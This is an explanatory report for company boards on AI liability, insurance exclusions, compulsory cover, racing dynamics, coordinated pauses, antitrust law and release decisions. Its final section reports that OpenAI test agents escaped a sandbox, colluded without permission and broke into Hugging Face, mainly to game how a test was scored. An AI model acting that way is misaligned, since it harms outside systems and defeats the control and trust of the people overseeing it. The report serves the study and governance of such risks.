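Most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over whether they cover it, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers are now settling the question by excluding AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply its own. Berkley's wording was the broadest and removed cover for any actual or alleged use of AI.

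In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August. No "admitted" product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state rules) was available to replace the lost cover.

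Many customers may not have noticed that insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding coverage for it. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits from concern about coverage. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects coverage disputes over how to interpret the exclusions. Companies now use AI to draft advertisements and screen job applicants, so a broad exclusion could defeat a defamation or discrimination claim that the old policy would have paid.

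New policies written for AI fill part of the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. This helps businesses that use unreliable tools, but the new policies generally pay at most tens of millions of dollars. Developers can buy somewhat more. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which would pay for at most 0.003% of the damage in the running example.

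Anthropic told prospective shareholders that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reports. This is true of an accident as large as the one in the example, because American property and liability insurers held roughly $1.1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, and they need it for every other risk they cover. But the industry can handle losses in the tens of billions, as it did when the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025 cost insurers about $40 billion. AI cover stops far below that, at a few hundred million dollars, because insurers do not know how to price more of it, not because they lack capacity.

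### Compulsory cover and insurers as regulators

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance, as most US states do for drivers. The premium would make a developer consider part of the potential harm to outsiders before releasing a model. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed that such a requirement can backfire. Insurers charge careless companies more if they can see how careful each company is, but if they can't, a fully insured company gains nothing from being careful and may take less care than it would with its own assets at stake.

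Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the required amount of cover. Cover of $20 billion would be enormous by current standards and would still pay for only 0.2% of the damage in the example. The case for compulsory cover therefore rests mostly on the hope that insurers would act as private regulators by inspecting developers, rewarding good practice and refusing the worst risks. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do this better than governments.

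Some of the best evidence for their view comes from underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied what happened when Michigan stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks and left station owners to buy private insurance. They estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Private premiums depended on each tank's risk, so owners had a reason to replace risky tanks.

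Evidence from other kinds of insurance is less encouraging. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who sell and buy insurance for company directors, and found that the insurers did almost nothing to monitor how their clients were run. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that compulsory car insurance led to more traffic deaths, the effect Shavell had warned of. Cyber insurance may be the closest comparison. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurers had done little to improve security, partly because they struggled to learn which precautions worked.

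Insurers seem to reduce risk where they can check a precaution cheaply and have seen enough losses to know that it matters. An inspector can find out the age of a fuel tank, but it is much harder to check whether a new model will follow its instructions in an unfamiliar situation, and its developer may not know either. However, there are few developers and their premiums would be large, so an insurer could afford specialist inspectors. It could begin with precautions that are easy to verify, such as disconnecting test environments from the internet.

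### A shared pool, as in nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 backed American nuclear operators' private insurance with a government guarantee. Congress amended it in 1975 to make the operators share the cost of a disaster. Each power plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in installments of at most about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Congress must then consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but it has not promised a particular amount.

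The arrangement makes every nuclear operator liable for the worst operator's mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators also set up their own body to inspect plants and share lessons. A similar liability pool could lead AI developers to do the same. Ten developers could match the nuclear pool's total by promising $1.6 billion each.

That would still cover only 0.16% of the accident in the example. Even if each of the ten developers were worth $500 billion and gave up everything, together they would cover half, and an accident at one would probably reduce the value of the others. The government would have to pay most of the cost or leave victims without compensation. A free public guarantee would also repeat the mistake of Michigan's fund. The government could charge developers a fee that fell as they became safer, but it would then have to measure the risk that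 insurers cannot price.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, and courts usually award them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's proposal would collect money before a catastrophe, and the amount would reflect the losses that nobody could recover afterward.

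In the running example, outsiders' expected uncompensated loss is $190 billion. If the developer could expect ten near misses to reach court over the same three years, each would carry punitive damages of $19 billion. The developer could pay because the damages would come due while it was still solvent. It would also have a strong reason to reduce the risk from 2% to 0.29%, since that would cut the award in each case to $2.7 billion.

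The calculation requires a court to estimate both the probability of a disaster and the number of near misses, and experts hired by the two sides could differ by a factor of 100. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. The proposal also cannot deter kinds of disaster that never happen on a smaller scale. And it gives developers a new reason to hide near misses, so it would need strict reporting rules.

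### The lawsuits so far

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a July incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in looks like one of Weil's near misses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

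California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

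If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the court could count many more violations, such as one for every misleading statement that reached a customer. A California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in 2022 after a judge counted misleading communications this way. Court orders could matter more than the penalties, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models before a larger accident happens.

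Other cases concern ordinary users of chatbots. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14. They accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Some of the states' demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. Even a liability of that size is less than a five-hundredth of the damage in the running example.

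According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. The most important ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against Character.AI to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google, which argued that it was only an investor and service provider. Shavell had suggested extending liability to wealthier parties with some control over the company that causes harm. A final ruling might have shown whether this could work for AI, but the case settled first.

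Lawmakers may change the rules before courts settle them. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to apply a directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. In the United States, several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that people misuse or that carry out attacks on their own, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

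### What a board should ask about its own cover

A board should see the wording of its policies, because a broker's summary may omit an exclusion added at the last renewal. It can ask:

- Which policies exclude AI, and do they exclude only generative AI or any use of AI?
- If one fault harms thousands of people, does the insurer treat it as one event or as thousands? A single event may quickly exhaust one limit, while separate events may each carry a deductible larger than the claim.
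- Does the cyber policy pay if the company's own agents break into somebody else's system, or only if an outsider attacks the company?
- What did managers tell the insurer about how they use and test AI? An insurer may cancel a policy if the answers were wrong.
- Which costs must the company pay itself? California, for example, bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution in Unfair Competition Law cases brought by its attorney general, so OpenAI cannot pass those costs to an insurer.

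Directors also need to check their own insurance coverage. Florida named Sam Altman personally in its suit against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Directors' and officers' insurance pays for legal defense and some settlements, but Berkley designed its broad AI exclusion for these policies, among others. Many directors' and officers' policies also exclude claims for bodily injury and property damage, which are likely after a serious accident.

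A company and its directors often share one insurance limit, so a shareholder lawsuit against the company could use it up before a director needs it. Boards can buy separate Side A cover, which pays only individuals, and only when the company cannot. If an accident bankrupted a developer, its directors would depend on this cover because the company could no longer pay their lawyers.

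## Weighing the gain from being first against harm to others

Suppose the developer in the running example could cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1% by delaying its next model to add safeguards. A rival would catch up meanwhile, and losing the lead would reduce the developer's value by $6 billion.

### Who would want the delay

The developer can lose at most $500 billion in the accident, so cutting the probability by one percentage point reduces its expected loss by at most $5 billion. The cut would cost $6 billion, so the developer declines to make it. Society's expected loss would fall by $100 billion, which is 1% of the $10 trillion at stake.

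The $100 billion fund owns 0.1% of the developer, so it would bear $6 million of the cost. It would save $5 million on that stake and about $100 million on the rest of its portfolio, so it would want the delay. It would still want the delay if the accident took just over 0.1% off the rest of the portfolio, instead of the assumed 10%. Founders and employees often hold most of their wealth in the developer's shares, so their calculation is similar to the developer's. Diversified funds seldom press for such delays, although they have a financial reason to.

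Much of the $6 billion would go to a rival as customers switch, so society wouldn't lose it. Society loses because people wait longer for a better model. If the model would have added a third of a percent to world output, a three-month delay would cost about $100 billion and cancel the whole benefit of delaying. But the developer loses its lead only if a rival offers a similar model in the meantime, and in that case the cost to society would be far lower.

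The developer refuses the safeguards because they would leave it $1 billion worse off. A fine, a subsidy or a large contract that depended on the safeguards could change its decision if it were worth slightly more than that.

### Does a careful company have to stay in front?

Developers often reply that if a careful company slows down, a careless one will take the lead and the world will be less safe. Simple arithmetic can test this claim. Suppose there is one rival, only the leader's system can cause the accident, and the delay lowers the company's chance of leading from 50% to 40%. The 2% and 1% now apply only if the company leads. If r is the chance of an accident when the rival leads, the total risk is:

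- without the delay, 0.5 × 2% + 0.5r = 1% + 0.5r
- with the delay, 0.4 × 1% + 0.6r = 0.4% + 0.6r

The delay cuts the risk from the company by 0.6 percentage points and raises the risk from the rival by 0.1r. It therefore lowers total risk if r is below 6% and raises it if r is higher.

| Accident chance if the rival leads | Total risk without the delay | Total risk with the delay | Change in society's expected loss |
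|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | $40 billion lower |
| 4% | 3.0% | 2.8% | $20 billion lower |
| 6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | None |
| 10% | 6.0% | 6.4% | $40 billion higher |

So the company can't justify refusing the delay just by showing that its rival is more dangerous, even if the rival is twice as dangerous as the company is today.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much of the lead the company would lose. If its chance of leading falls from p₀ to p₁, and its own accident risk falls from a₀ to a₁, the break-even value of r is

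a₀ + p₁(a₀ − a₁)/(p₀ − p₁)

If the chance of leading fell only to 45%, the rival's risk would have to exceed 11% before the delay did harm. If the chance fell to 30%, the threshold would be 3.5%. So a company far ahead of its rivals has the weakest excuse for refusing a short delay.

A board that hears this argument from its managers should ask for evidence, including an estimate of the rival's accident risk made with the same tests and definitions as the estimate of its own. Such an estimate is hard to get because companies can seldom examine one another's unreleased models. They also disclose incidents differently, so a count of public incidents could make a secretive company look safer than an open one.

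The board also needs to know which rival would move ahead. If the lead would pass to another careful company, a reckless one in third place doesn't affect the decision. The board should also ask how the new leader would respond to the delay. Suppose that rival's risk is 8%, which is above the threshold. If it copies enough of the safeguards to bring its risk below about 7.7%, the delay makes the world safer.

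Companies are also poor judges of how careful they are. If two developers each have a 2% risk but each believes the other's is 10%, both will refuse to slow down. The total risk then stays at 2%, even though the same safeguards at both companies would have cut it to 1%.

The assumption that only the leader can cause the accident favors the companies making the argument. If a company in second place can cause it too, falling behind does not transfer the danger to somebody else, and the case for adding safeguards is stronger. However, the calculation includes only accidents, so a developer that fears how an authoritarian government would use advanced AI would have to add that harm to the rival's side of the calculation.

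### A model of the race

In the running example, the developer skimps on safety partly because outsiders bear most of the loss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that competitors may cut corners on safety even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower ability by taking less care. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e measures enmity between teams, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

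Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

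s = μ/(en)

At this equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. A high μ makes the race safer because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

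| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information about each other's progress all raise the risk here. The strongest team cuts safety to stay ahead when it knows that the second is close behind, but it has no particular reason to do so if it knows nothing about its rivals' progress.

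There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams cut corners and they are less likely to win against many others. When ability matters little and enmity is moderate, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than only their own.

Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single race with a single prize, whereas AI developers release one system after another and earn money from each. A commenter on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page suggested that a team may need some safety for its AI to be useful at all, which the model leaves out. Business customers will not pay for an agent that deletes their files, so competition rewards at least the kinds of safety that customers can see.

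A later model by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, published in 2020 as *To Regulate or Not*, lets the race run over many rounds. Companies can earn money along the way and copy strategies that do well, but they risk a setback if they ignore safety. The result depends heavily on how long it takes to win. If the race can be won quickly, companies that ignore safety tend to do better than the others, and society is worse off. If the race is long, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, and strict rules for everyone would do harm. A board that believes a decisive lead is a year away should therefore worry more about the race than one that expects decades of ordinary competition.

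### Anthropic's case for staying in front

Anthropic has made the careful-leader argument more openly than its rivals. Its original 2023 safety framework committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the revised policy, Anthropic warned that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

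Anthropic also gave practical reasons: its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, governments had been slow to regulate, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

That condition fits the arithmetic above, since a company with a clear lead can delay with little risk of losing its lead. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant. It may already be leading. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and objected to letting the industry police itself.

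In June, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Institute's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider public deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

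On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cite the February decision. The center's newsletter, "AISN #86" (November 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Both groups could agree that Anthropic's words and conduct conflict, even if they disagreed about which it should change.

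*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, addresses the same charge, though Amodei does not present it as a reply to the statement. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them. One mechanism is recruitment. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, but says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

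Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it does not.

Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This concession weakens the Race to the Top as a reason to refuse a delay. If rivals copy good practices, a delay spent on better safeguards could lower their risk too, and in the example above a fall from 8% to just under 7.7% was enough to favor the delay. An outsider would need evidence that rivals changed their practices after Anthropic acted, because a rival can show more interest in a practice without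 adopting it.

Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. According to Mowshowitz, the essay also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If so, competition with China is a poor reason for American companies to refuse a modest delay that they all share.

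### Why rivals might agree and then cheat

A shared delay changes the developer's calculation because nobody loses the lead. Suppose two identical developers each consider the safeguards, which save each of them $5 billion. If only one delays, it loses $6 billion of business and the other gains it. If both delay, each loses just $1 billion from postponed sales. Leaving aside any harm that one company's accident would do to the other, the results are:

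| | Second developer delays | Second developer does not |
|---|---|---|
| First developer delays | Each gains $4 billion | First loses $1 billion, second gains $6 billion |
| First developer does not | First gains $6 billion, second loses $1 billion | No change for either |

Both companies would rather delay together than not at all. But each does better by not delaying, whatever the other does, so a promise alone will not keep them from cheating. A company that cheats gains an extra $2 billion, so the expected penalty must be larger than that to deter cheating. The penalty itself must exceed $4 billion if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and $20 billion if they catch one in ten.

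Without such an arrangement, a request to pause can have little effect. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training for six months. Felstead notes that the letter received tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

By 2026, people inside the industry were making these calls. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts a July appeal by 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. Employees have some influence because developers compete hard to hire them. Many also own shares that could fall in value if their employer slowed down, which makes their support more persuasive than that of people with nothing to lose.

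*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a three-step plan. Each developer would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei said in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. Giving evaluators this access does little to slow Anthropic, but it would make cheating easier to detect if a later agreement set limits.

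Six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the end of September on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Inspections under the accord could support a later agreement on the speed of AI development, but better controls inside each company do not remove the incentive to race.

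In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and cite OpenAI's own pause in September, which came "at a real competitive cost". According to Constantin, the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without compliance checks and penalties, each developer would still have an incentive to cheat.

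### What a shared limit would measure

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, its loss L is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words.

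OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, a disadvantage he thought worth accepting for the sake of shared safety measures. In the racing model, such openness can make competitors take more risks. But developers cannot enforce a limit on capability if they keep their capabilities secret, so it makes sense to agree on limits and disclosure together.

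In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to collaborate. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains these drawbacks with figures.

The measure doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached a limit on loss first, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

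Companies could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit that covered only pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic reports evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

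Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that a limit should prevent. They also leave more room to dispute whether a company has exceeded the limit, and a company under commercial pressure will argue that it hasn't. The companies could let an outside evaluator decide, at least for the less clear-cut measures.

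### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn some agreements as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

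The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal agreement between the companies, but one company's failed test can still stop another's product. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

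Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead suggests that a court might treat catastrophic AI risk more sympathetically, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses to find out.

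Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the first such lawsuit, which claimed in September that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. A plaintiff can use a company's public support for another company's proposal as evidence of an agreement, though that support alone does not prove one. Even a promise to slow down if rivals do the same carries some risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, for using a public call with analysts to invite its competitor to end a price war. Whether the FTC would treat a safety pledge the same way is unsettled.

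AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as digging a moat against competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". This suspicion has an economic basis, because a joint delay can raise profits even if it does nothing for safety. Two companies that stop spending heavily to overtake each other both save money, while their customers wait longer for better products.

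The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of competition experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the authorities would help. One expert noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors, so their answers are not a representative survey, but they give notably little support to what the AI companies want.

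Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit. Congress could offer more certainty by requiring every developer to stop when its model reached a defined level of danger. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, as Felstead observes, but nothing suggests that such a law is imminent. The EU also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that bring benefits shared with consumers, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave a substantial amount of it.

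Companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay anything. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. One established route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The Act suits work on shared tests better than a promise to hold back products. A board can ask its lawyers to keep joint testing separate from release decisions, so that engineers can compare methods for detecting dangerous models while each company decides alone when to release its products.

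## Deciding when to slow down, hold back or limit a release

A developer can act without waiting for its rivals, though some options cost far more than others. It can monitor its models more closely, train a smaller model or pause training. Once a model is finished, the developer can release it only to selected users, keep it for its own staff, shelve it, or withdraw it after launch.

| Option | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
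|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | Harmful behavior that lasts long enough for someone to notice and stop it | Very fast attacks, behavior the monitors miss, alerts that nobody acts on |
| Smaller training run | A sudden jump to abilities that the safeguards can't handle | Dangers from models that already exist |
| Pause in training | Accidents during training, and new abilities before the safeguards are ready | Testing and use of existing models; rivals that carry on |
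| Limited release | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by an approved user, stolen access, accidents inside the company |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Accidents inside the company, theft of the model |
| Shelving | Harm from that model, if staff stop using it too | The same fault in the next model |
| Withdrawal | Further harm from a model already on sale | Harm already done, and any copies outside the company |

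The table is ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though a long pause in training can easily cost more than a limited release. Withdrawal tends to cost the most because customers have already built products on the model. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026).

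A more expensive option does not always give more protection. For example, keeping a model inside the company does nothing to prevent an accident during testing, but better monitoring might. OpenAI tried most of these options between July and November 2026.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on their own, in an environment without open internet access. The agents escaped that environment, cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and said it had turned off some of the models' usual protections to measure their full abilities. The agents involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, but a research model that OpenAI never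 meant to release did most of the damage.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorized communication and internet access in late May. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the people who handled it let testing resume without realizing how the agents had been communicating. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation either (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). If OpenAI had halted one evaluation in May, it would have given up far less than it did later.

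OpenAI was not monitoring the research model at the time. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused on the week of July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their report. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

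OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". No limit on releases would have prevented it, because the model mainly responsible was already restricted to internal use.

### The August pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume.

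On August 7, OpenAI announced a separate concern about Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

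OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

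OpenAI also extended its monitoring with automated detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. The system is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the work.

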